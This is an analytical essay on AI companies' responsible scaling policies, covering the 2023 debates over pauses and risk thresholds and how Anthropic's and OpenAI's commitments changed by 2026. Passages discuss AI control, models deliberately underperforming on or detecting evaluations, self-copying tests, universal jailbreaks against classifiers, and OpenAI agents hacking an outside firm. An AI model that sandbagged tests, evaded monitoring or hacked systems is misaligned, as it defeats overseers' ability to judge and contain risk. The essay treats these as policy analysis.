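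Some of Christiano's readers wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers would have to stop unless they could rule out dangers nobody had thought of. Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were a good reason for concern, but wrote, "I don't think you get to move the burden of proof by fiat". In his view, anyone who wanted governments or companies to act would have to convince them first.

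Christiano saw a small but real risk even below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold. He would have voted for a lower threshold, or for stricter protections on any system larger than LLaMA, a language model that Meta had released that year. Since he did not expect most decision-makers to agree, he said he would state his view and then look for a workable compromise. One reader told him that he was among the most influential people on the subject and should try harder to change people's minds before settling for a compromise.

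### Why not simply pause?

Christiano wrote that a global, long-lasting and effectively enforced pause on the most advanced AI would reduce risk significantly more than RSPs. The pause would also have to cover developing and producing some kinds of computing hardware. He did not expect governments to agree to it without much clearer evidence of danger, and he thought it would have major drawbacks, so he did not want it to be the only option. He believed that RSPs could provide most of the benefit and appeal to more people.

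He was much less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, with no limit on new hardware. It would slow AI down at first, but it would also create an overhang of unused chips, and some of the work would move to countries with weaker rules. In the comments he said it was an open question whether the world would make up 10%, 50% or 90% of the delay.

Whether such a pause helps at all depends on the answer. By the earlier formula, a one-year delay is worth 1 − *cv* years, where *c* is this share and *v* is the value of a year close to the danger relative to a year now. If *v* is 1.4, the pause is worth 0.86 of a year when developers make up 10% of the delay, 0.3 when they make up half, and −0.26 when they make up 90%. These values exclude the harm from moving development to less careful places. Christiano said he ended up "ambivalent".

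One reader asked Christiano which places he had in mind, arguing that Silicon Valley was already close to the most permissive place on Earth for technology companies. Christiano answered that if the West paused, any country that did not pause would be more permissive by definition. He did not think any country's rules meaningfully reduced the risk of catastrophe at the time, but he thought the United States, the European Union and Britain were by far the closest to having rules that would.

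Christiano favoured action by individual governments. He wrote that if they shared his view of the risk, they should already be requiring extra protections before any company trained a model larger than existing ones. Some protections, such as much better security, might take long enough to cause a temporary pause. Governments could also limit annual growth in the effective computing power used for training.

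A company that keeps its own RSP faces a smaller version of the same problem, because its rivals can continue while it waits. METR suggested an escape clause that might in some cases let a company continue if it believed that its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

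Christiano told Patel that a policy would still be useful in that situation. A company could say what it would do if everyone behaved responsibly, such as keeping the risk to 1% or a couple of per cent, and explain why a competitor's weaker precautions worried it. Governments could act on that specific complaint more easily than on a general fear that somebody was being careless. With such a clause, though, a company that gets a dangerous test result is promising only that it will either stop or admit publicly that it is taking the risk.

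### Karnofsky's compromise and Hubinger's pause

Karnofsky also published a defence of RSPs that month. He worked at Open Philanthropy at the time and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and in roughly the way they were then working. He saw a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years, and did not think protections could be ready by then.

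Karnofsky wrote that if everyone had shared his views, the world would have paused all general improvements to AI and production of the most useful chips. Work would have resumed only when it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk, and then paused again. He thought this cycle might take decades. He supported RSPs as a compromise with people who saw less danger, and hoped that a law requiring pauses under certain conditions would be easier to pass if companies had already accepted the principle.

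Karnofsky was more open to a pause in one country than Christiano was. He thought an American law against training models larger than the current ones would probably be good if the public broadly supported it and it was meant to last until people had a scientific way to bound the risk. He held this view even if there were no limits on hardware and no progress on international enforcement. He thought the law would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. A pause by executive order, which the next president might cancel, would in his view be bad. He had little confidence in either judgement. He and Christiano disagreed mostly about how other countries would react.

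Evan Hubinger, who disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy, went further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of what would end it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into their RSPs. He thought a government would know what to do if asked to "enact an RSP", but not if asked to "pause AI". He also expected companies to give up possible future profits more readily than present ones.

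Hubinger distinguished tests of what a model can do from tests of what it would choose to do. He thought that careful researchers could make the tests of ability reliable, but that nobody yet knew how to test reliably what a model would choose. His plan therefore left a deliberate gap for researchers to fill later:

1. Companies promise to stop when a model reaches certain abilities, and to resume only when they meet set targets for safety and security.
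2. Governments turn these promises into law.
3. Researchers learn to understand the inside of a model well enough to rule out deception, and governments make this check compulsory for any model that might be able to take over.
4. A company that cannot pass the check stays blocked and moves its people from scaling to interpretability.

A strength of the plan is that it leads to a long stop instead of a catastrophe if the research in step 3 fails. But the stop depends on step 2. In early 2025, a reader wrote that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", though RSPs backed by international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that his story had included government from the second step. The reader also thought that by early 2025 there was no likely path to getting even 80% of companies to adopt a reasonable policy if powerful AI came soon.

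Christiano, Karnofsky and Hubinger all said in 2023 that they wanted regulation, but they put different weight on a pause. Hubinger presented RSPs as the best way to get one, and Christiano valued them partly because they made one more likely. In his 2026 essay, Karnofsky wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal for him. He had mainly wanted companies to work harder on protections, try out practices that laws could later require, and help build agreement about the risks, all of which a policy with an escape clause can achieve even if no company ever pauses.

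The pause Christiano called for in his November 2026 interview with Patel was also conditional, since it was meant to last until companies had better security. In 2023 he had told Patel that security was one of the first protections a company should have, well before a leak could be catastrophic. Three years later he thought the leading companies' security was still not strong enough.

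## Were responsible scaling policies too easy on the labs?

Critics began attacking RSPs within weeks of METR's proposal, mostly for requiring too little of AI companies. Christiano agreed with much of their criticism of the policies companies had actually written, and he wanted more of it. He thought it could push developers to do better and help persuade governments to demand more than the companies offered. But he thought even a weak policy was significantly better than none, and he did not accept that conditional commitments were a bad idea in themselves.

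The commenter who had helped with Anthropic's tests worried that critics might accidentally encourage companies to say as little as possible, because a company that publishes a policy can be attacked for it while one that publishes nothing escapes notice. The commenter asked anyone who criticised one company's policy to also name the prominent companies that had none and say that having none was worse.

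### No stated level of risk

Simeon Campos made the most detailed case against the existing policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Campos worked on AI standards and had spent several months studying how other dangerous industries handle safety. In those industries, managing a risk means showing that it is below a declared acceptable level. An operator first sets that level as a probability of a given amount of harm. It then searches systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely and how bad each failure would be, and changes the design until the risk is below the limit. Afterwards, the operator keeps checking the risk and tells the people exposed to it how large it is.

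The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires that a reactor design in theory suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years. The best operating plants are at about once in a million years.

RSPs leave out the first step and start from what a model can do. One of METR's examples of a dangerous ability was helping most people with a life sciences degree develop a bioweapon about as well as specialists can. Campos asked whether it would be fine if a model could help only a tenth of them. Nobody can answer this without a limit on the risk. Anthropic's policy described an ASL-3 model as "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world, which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. If such a model did escape, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky.

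Campos wanted an independent panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts to estimate the danger from an ASL-3 model. He suggested questions such as how likely Russia or China was to steal it within a year, and what might happen next. Suppose the panel put the chance of theft at 20% a year, the chance that a stolen model leaks at 25%, and the chance that somebody uses a leaked model to kill a great many people at 2%. The annual risk by this route would be

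0.2 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the company had promised to stay below 0.01%, it would have to cut this risk tenfold, and outsiders could see which of the three steps it was working on.

These numbers are invented, and a real panel would have little evidence for its own. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.004% to 2.7%, so the same model could pass or fail. Campos responded to this sort of doubt by saying that nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s, when reactor failures were too rare to show how often to expect them. The engineers made estimates anyway, and he thought this had made the industry more careful. He also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew how likely an ASL-3 system was to cause human extinction in a given year, and their answers went as high as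 5%. This was an informal survey of people who were probably more worried than most, but Anthropic had published no figure to compare it with.

Christiano largely accepted this criticism. In his October 2023 essay he had asked for better tests with "a clearer relationship to risk". Campos in turn admitted that the general standards he used for comparison were also insufficient, since a company could follow every step and still build something dangerous. He added that most people who worked on European standards considered them weak.

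Hubinger replied that Campos had written almost entirely about whether the existing policies were sufficient, when everybody agreed that they were not. He thought the real disagreement was over whether turning RSPs into law would make better laws easier to pass later. Campos doubted there would be time. He asked for an example of any industry that had substantially raised weak standards within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes. Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to give governments repeated opportunities to act.

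That answer depends on having enough years for several rounds of revision. Having that much time seemed likely given Christiano's forecasts from 2023, but it seems much less likely given his forecasts from November 2026.

### Promises with a way out

Campos objected most strongly to what he called the "white knight clause", METR's escape clause for companies with reckless rivals. He argued that every company sees itself as one of the good ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would say they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and the French company Mistral would say they were keeping AI from being controlled by a few. A company using the clause would have to justify itself to the government, but Campos thought this would deter little if the government was so inattentive that a company had to rescue the world.

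He credited Anthropic with a weaker version. Its 2023 policy could be loosened substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the government. ControlAI, a campaign group run by people from the AI company Conjecture, told the public that policies like this let companies opt out whenever a rival might beat them. A commenter with no settled view on RSPs called that misleading, which was true of the 2023 text. The claim was more accurate as a prediction, because Anthropic later loosened its pledge (AI Now Institute, *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*).

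Critics and defenders also disagreed about whether Anthropic's first policy contained a pause at all. One reader pointed out that before building an ASL-3 model, Anthropic mostly had to finish a list of security measures, which it could do whenever it liked. A defender answered that the company would still have to stop if a model reached the threshold before the list was finished. Both were right about the text, which would make Anthropic pause until it finished the security work but did not yet define what a model would have to do to trigger a pause.

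Anthropic had promised to settle that later, when it defined ASL-4. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Greenblatt guessed a 60% chance of tests and some specific protections for ASL-4 within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka worried about the other 40%, in which people would have stopped criticising Anthropic because of a promise it had not kept. He thought most people in AI safety already worked for companies trying to build AGI, and that those who objected later might depend too much on good relations with these companies for anyone to listen.

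Greenblatt suggested that outsiders should withhold their full endorsement until they saw the details. He also wanted employees to write down in advance the conditions under which they would loudly quit, so that they could not talk themselves into staying a little longer each time. Christiano also wanted Anthropic to be clearer about ASL-4 or, where that was impossible, to explain who would decide whether its protections were adequate, and how.

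### A reassuring name

Christiano wrote that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right name, and several critics thought the name did real harm. Habryka said it implied that companies could scale responsibly and should normally keep going. He proposed "conditional pause commitments", which Greenblatt also preferred, although that name left out the protections. Campos suggested "voluntary safety commitments", and said the honest name for a policy that accepted a 1% risk of catastrophe would be "catastrophic scaling". OpenAI used "risk-informed development policy" instead, because a model can become much more capable without becoming larger.

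The wording mattered more once governments adopted it. Britain put "responsible capability scaling" on the agenda of the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Guardian's *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears* (2023) quotes Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, as saying the aim was to let politicians go home and say they had done something, when "the actual policy is nothing". Jack Stilgoe, an academic who studies science policy and was not part of the campaign for a pause, wrote in *Figuring on Biggering* that proposals of this kind could not be relied on for an honest assessment of AI risk.

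A commenter called Remmelt described RSPs as "safety-washing", or using the language of safety to make a dangerous activity look acceptable. Anthropic had written that its policy focused on risks where a model "directly causes large scale devastation". Remmelt read this as permission to continue until Anthropic's own staff and trustees thought such a disaster was likely enough. If governments then wrote the companies' framework into law, the companies would have designed their own supervision.

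Greenblatt gave a good reason why even an insincere policy might be useful. Employees who want to object or blow the whistle have a stronger case if they can point to a written rule that their company is breaking. This answers the charge that RSPs do nothing, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that they reassure people, because the public and most politicians would hear the name without reading the rules.

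ControlAI campaigned against the policy by hiring a truck to circle Parliament Square in London, playing a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. The back of the truck read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". One of his employees at ARC saw the video as an attack on him, while others thought it used him as an authority on the risk. It is fair to ask Christiano why companies should keep developing AI at all if he thinks a takeover is that likely.

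### Does a milder policy make a pause less likely?

Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour pressed this question in the essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed progress towards AGI would already have stopped in a saner world, but publicly supported only what they thought politicians would accept. They called this lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also wrote that when they asked for a stop, people told them most of the field disagreed, and developers used this against them. METR had presented RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, which made a moratorium sound extreme.

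The essay called Christiano "the loudest silence". It added that anyone who believed a saner world would stop could easily disprove the charge by saying so publicly.

On the same day, Christiano wrote in his essay on RSPs that an immediate pause would be the safest choice in an ideal world, so the accusation of silence was soon out of date. A reader also rejected the definition of lying, arguing that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without deceiving anyone, as long as they do not hide their preference for $20.

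Joe Collman made a more careful version of the argument in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter, *AI #35*. Collman wanted everyone with significant influence on policy to know that experts considered a stop a good or ideal solution, and that the only arguments against it were about whether it could be achieved in the right form. He thought a stop was much less likely if they did not know this. Another commenter replied that campaigns suffer when they press scientists to back the most extreme policy, and that climate scientists would not help their cause by announcing that the end of capitalism would stop global warming. The response was that people can say what would work without campaigning for it, and can add in the same statement what they think is practical.

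Christiano's essay only partly met Collman's standard. Christiano said the ideal pause would be safer, but he said so in the middle of an argument for something else, and he also thought such a pause would have significant downsides even if governments could agree on it.

The harm from a milder policy depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% with no new rules, 16% with voluntary RSPs and 5% with a strict law.

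- If the law has a 10% chance of passing, the risk without RSPs is 18.5%. RSPs reduce it even if they destroy the law's chances completely, because it is then 16%.
- If the law has a 40% chance of passing, the risk without RSPs is 14%. RSPs now do harm if they lower the law's chances to less than about 18%.

Christiano thought the world was much closer to the first case. One reader disagreed and cited surveys in which the public supported a strongly enforced global pause. Another doubted that this support would last if the pause also covered chips, because that would eliminate many jobs and hurt the stock market.

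Karnofsky argued in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that RSPs were worth having whether or not voters wanted rules much stricter than companies liked. If voters did, he expected politicians to treat the companies' own policy as a minimum. If they did not, including conditional pauses in the industry's standards at all would be a major gain. But he admitted that governments might consider RSPs sufficient and do nothing more. His argument is weakest when support for strict rules is real but not very firm, because legislators may then welcome a reason to do less. One reader objected to any compromise, given that Anthropic's chief executive had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and compared it to negotiating with a murderer about how many limbs to give up.

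Supporters of the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, had another complaint. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that a company that pauses until it thinks its work is safe faces the same competitive pressure to restart as it did to race. The commenter wanted outsiders to decide when the company may continue, and thought nobody should assume in advance that the pause will be temporary. This is an objection to voluntary policies, and Christiano agreed that these could not replace regulation.

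Hubinger wrote in the same discussion that he would be very surprised if the next generation of models carried a substantial risk of extinction. A second supporter of the letter shared this intuition, but did not trust anyone's intuition enough to put the chance below 1% for each tenfold increase in computing power. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means an expected 80 million deaths. Christiano's view that a company could defensibly continue in 2023 depended on something like Hubinger's confidence, and neither man had a test that could justify that confidence.

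By November 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had something like an RSP, and several other companies had promised to publish one by February 2025, according to Zach Stein-Perlman's *The current state of RSPs* (2024). The idea spread as its supporters had hoped, but that does not show whether it made strict laws more or less likely.

### What can the tests miss?

Even a strict RSP enforced by governments would depend on noticing danger in time. Some readers of *RSPs are pauses done right* thought Hubinger was too confident that careful researchers could reliably test what a model can do. To rule out misuse, testers must get as much out of a model as anyone ever will, including people with better tools not yet invented. The commenter who had helped with Anthropic's tests wanted testers to spend about $1,000 of computing power on each task and to train the model on similar tasks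 first. This makes it harder to underestimate a model, but it doesn't show what the model could do with later tools.

Models might also perform badly on tests on purpose. Greenblatt thought testers could mostly deal with this by first checking whether a model was capable of interfering with its tests, which he expected to be easier than preventing the interference. Habryka was more worried about the companies, because a test that worked well on an ordinary model might fail on one that a company had spent billions of dollars getting past it.

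Greenblatt partly agreed. He thought researchers could probably tell when a model might be dangerous, at least once the risk of catastrophe passed about 1%, though detecting a risk of 0.1% might be harder. He was much less sure that they could show that a model with dangerous abilities was safe to use. An RSP needs only tests for danger until a model crosses the limit, but after that it depends on tests that show the model is safe.

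His own hope for the second was control, his term for showing that a model could not do serious harm without getting caught, even if it tried. He gave a 70% chance that researchers could make a good case for this with early systems that greatly speed up AI research. He expected control to cut the risk three- to fivefold while making the models perhaps half as useful. He said it would stop working as models became more capable.

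To get early warning, Christiano suggested testing for something easier than causing a catastrophe. In the comments on his essay, he said this was why he had recommended testing whether a model could copy itself and survive without help. He thought this was probably easier for an AI than almost anything catastrophic, such as organizing a coup or starting an intelligence explosion, so a model that failed the test should be unable to do those things. But he was slightly nervous about how prominent the test had become, because a model copying itself sounded like science fiction to most people and was not obviously a disaster.

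The method works only if models gain the abilities in that order. A model that was poor at renting servers and keeping itself running but very good at biology would pass the test while already dangerous. The model also has to try its best on the test. Christiano said in Toronto in 2026 that AI systems could notice tests and adjust their behaviour, so this assumption had become less reliable by then.

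Dangers that nobody has thought of are even harder to address. One critic compared RSPs to training an AI on the questions in its exam. If developers fix every problem they know about and then test only for those problems, they learn little about other problems from a perfect score. The critic suggested keeping some known problems secret from the people who design the protections, to see whether their methods also solved problems they had not heard of. This would be a useful check, but it could not cover kinds of failure that nobody had imagined. Christiano shared the concern but thought critics still had to persuade companies and governments.

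### Could a very good policy cut the risk tenfold?

The limits of testing can be compared directly with Christiano's claim that a very good RSP might reduce risk tenfold. Let *u* be the share of the risk that comes without a warning, and *s* the share of warnings that people respond to successfully. If the risk is 20% to begin with, the policy leaves

20% × (1 − (1 − *u*)*s*)

| Share of risk without a warning | Half of responses succeed | 80% succeed | 95% succeed | All succeed |
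|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 12% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 4% |
| 50% | 15% | 12% | 10.5% | 10% |

If half the risk comes without a warning, perfect compliance only halves the risk. A tenfold reduction, to 2%, requires tests to give a useful warning in at least 90% of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe. Christiano expected warnings in most cases. If he was right, his claim depends mainly on *s*.

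The commenter who called the tenfold claim "wild" was willing to assume the tests worked almost perfectly, but he doubted that people could respond well enough if alignment was very hard.

Christiano had guessed that if alignment stayed unsolved, people would have perhaps a 50% chance of holding off AI development for many years. This limits how much the policy can reduce risk. Suppose half of the 20% risk lies in futures where even a long, well-funded pause does not solve alignment. If people hold off AI in only half of those futures, 5 percentage points of risk remain, so even if the policy removed the other half of the risk entirely, the total reduction would be only fourfold. For a tenfold reduction, at most a fifth of the original risk can lie in such futures.

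Christiano was sympathetic to the idea that more than 10% of the risk came from futures where developers would have to build AI in a fundamentally different way. He thought a good RSP might help even there, because it could make the dangerous kind of AI impractical and push developers to look for another. That is plausible if a safer kind exists, but the rules would have to be strict enough to make companies abandon the method they have built their business on.

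Christiano and the commenter also disagreed about how strict the standards would have to be. The commenter thought Christiano's minimum, identifying 90% of unsafe systems, was too low because it would probably let one through if many developers each submitted several. A stricter standard, the commenter thought, would make the pause longer. But Christiano expected the leading companies to have studied dangerous systems for years by then, so anyone who claimed to be the only developer to have solved safety would face extreme scrutiny. He also expected people to learn from errors, so the chance of missing an unsafe system would not be a fixed 10% each time.

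The commenter raised another problem, which went unresolved. A company might release a model's weights after it passed every test, and people might later find ways to make it much more capable, when nobody could recall the copies. Christiano pointed out that a good RSP would base its precautions on dangerous abilities whether or not a model was open, but the commenter was concerned about abilities that appear after release.

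The commenter first thought that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove only about 5% of the risk. He later raised this to about 20%, after realising that he had partly been thinking of what the small AI safety community could achieve. In March 2026 he added that he no longer agreed with his low estimate of what a strong international treaty could achieve. Greenblatt, who agreed with most of Christiano's essay, thought a fivefold reduction in risk was more realistic than a tenfold one. He also estimated a higher initial risk than Christiano, so he did not expect RSPs to bring it down to 1%.

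In a later review of the dialogue, Greenblatt was more cynical about voluntary policies. He wished he had said that companies probably would not pause on their own, and that the best hope for such policies was to build agreement and encourage work on protections. He also doubted that companies would commit in advance to tests they could not cheat. He suggested instead that they let an independent reviewer see their internal evidence and tell the public how large the risk was. The reviewer could respond to dangers the company had not foreseen when it wrote its policy, but could not make the company stop.

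## Did the companies keep their conditional commitments?

The companies kept some of their commitments. The leading AI companies adopted policies like the ones Christiano wanted, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold. But in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause if its protections fell behind, because it did not want to stop while less careful rivals continued.

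Christiano made several predictions in his October 2023 essay, and METR made others in the proposal he had helped to design. By December 2026 they had turned out as follows:

| Prediction from 2023 | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several developers would adopt such policies | Borne out | OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic within eight months |
| The policies would create urgency about protections | Borne out | Anthropic built better filters to meet its own requirements |
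| Signs of dangerous abilities would probably come before a catastrophe | Borne out so far | Companies found worrying abilities in biology and hacking |
| The policies would make a pause more likely if protections were late | Unsettled | OpenAI paused some work in 2026, but Anthropic dropped its promise |
| Outside criticism and experience would lead to better policies | Refuted for the promise to pause, unsettled otherwise | Companies disclosed more but left themselves more room to continue |
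| The policies would make effective regulation easier | Unsettled | New laws require published policies, but nobody knows whether stricter laws would otherwise have passed |
| Voluntary policies would not be enough | Borne out | Companies could rewrite them and control what outsiders saw |
| A very good policy could cut risk perhaps tenfold | Unsettled | No company has put one fully into practice |

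### Who adopted them?

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) described both as broadly similar to its own policy and counted them among its successes.

That same month, sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments at a government summit in Seoul. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as companies from China and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. Several missed the deadline for publishing a framework.

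METR had hoped that companies would learn from each other's policies, and to some extent they did. In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its separate reports on abilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. It also said that Meta's framework had helped it decide which dangers to track.

But Anthropic's revisions removed or narrowed three features that Christiano had praised in its first policy:

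- **Fixed test results.** In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance. Its staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. The company thought fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious.
- **A definition of ASL-4 in advance.** In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It did add thresholds for helping state weapons programmes and for automating AI research.
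- **The security goal for ASL-3.** In May 2025 it narrowed the range of employees whom its security had to stop from stealing a model.

Anthropic also changed how it used the self-copying test that Christiano had recommended as an early warning. Passing the test had originally triggered stricter protections. From October 2024 it triggered only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the ability to self-copy was enough on its own to make ASL-3 necessary.

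Some of these changes may have been reasonable responses to experience. But together they made it harder for outsiders to tell when Anthropic had to act, and making that clear was one of Christiano's main reasons for wanting a public policy.

Anthropic also admitted to small lapses in the first year of its policy. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques seem more serious than the delay, since a test that underestimates a model's abilities may fail to trigger the policy.

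### What happened when Claude Opus 4 reached a threshold?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. The threshold for these safeguards was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not established that it could.

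One set of safeguards was meant to stop people from using the model to build weapons. The plan Anthropic had published in October 2024 had four layers:

1. Anthropic would give fewer restrictions only to users it had vetted.
2. Separate AI models, called classifiers, would read requests and answers as they came in and block dangerous ones.
3. Other classifiers would examine conversations again afterwards.
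4. Staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

Random classifier mistakes matter much less than a weakness that someone can use repeatedly. Suppose someone needs ten dangerous answers to build a weapon, and the classifiers miss 5% of dangerous requests at random. The chance that all ten requests get through on the first attempt is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. But a universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on almost any question, could get all ten answers.

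The other safeguards were meant to stop people from stealing the model's weights. For example, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve access to the weights.

Anthropic says its policy led it to develop more accurate classifiers and that it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. This is the company's judgement of its own policy, but it fits Christiano's prediction well, because staff knew what protections a more capable model would need and had them ready when the model arrived.

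But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. That may be right, but when a company changes a standard a week before having to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has corrected a mistake or made the standard easier to meet. Christiano had asked for independent oversight of such changes in 2023.

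Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and rivals to act, but the evidence failed to persuade them. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which didn't prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. This uncertainty was enough reason for Anthropic to add classifiers, but it was a weak argument for asking a whole industry to stop.

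The safeguards for Opus 4 were ready in time, so this case did not show whether Anthropic would pause if they weren't.

### Could OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival did?

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches "High", and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". The framework did not yet specify adequate safeguards for Critical models, and it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it did.

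OpenAI also included a provision about competitors. If another company released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements in that area on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other company did.
- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
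- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, put this more briefly as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line.

These conditions are stricter than the short version suggests, but they could still let a company weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 40%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, although 40 times as many dangerous requests would get through as before. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this. But OpenAI could argue that anyone it turned away would use the rival's model, so its own filters made little difference. Any company could use the same argument once one competitor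 had become careless.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The post also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities, which became a practical problem sixteen months later.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its unreleased Astra model. A model has Critical abilities if, for example, it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused some work and slowed Astra's development, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. It also tightened its restrictions on testing the model, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model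 on Security Concerns*.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI said that, as new precautions, it was securing its research environments, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and doing more alignment research.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after the pause (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for hacking. The Japanese news site ITmedia NEWS (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open its more advanced functions in stages.

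This is probably the closest any company has come to the conditional pause that Christiano described. OpenAI reacted to a possible danger without waiting for proof, and it improved its protections before releasing the model. But its rule had been to halt development, and OpenAI paused only some of that work. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue.

It is also unclear how much the policy contributed to the pause. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident as another reason for its new precautions, and it might have slowed down after its agents hacked an outside firm even without a written rule.

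### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

Anthropic's first policy said that its safety levels "implicitly" required the company to pause training temporarily if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). In October 2024 Anthropic repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

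The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter protections are mostly among the industry recommendations, about which Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies, also describes the earlier version as including a commitment to pause.

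The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined "highly capable" roughly as able to double the speed of AI progress compared with 2018–2024.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
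- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when competition puts the most pressure on a company. The second is also hard to trigger. If Anthropic has four relevant competitors and each has an independent 70% chance of being careful enough, there is only a 24% chance that all four are. Even if all four are, Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them.

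Anthropic mainly argued that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine the pace of development, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave three further reasons. It said that test results had been more ambiguous than it expected, that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that some of the protections it had planned for later models might be impossible for a single company. It cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably require government help.

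Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. This defence is reasonable, because weak definitions would have left the promise formally in place, and outsiders might not have noticed the change for some time.

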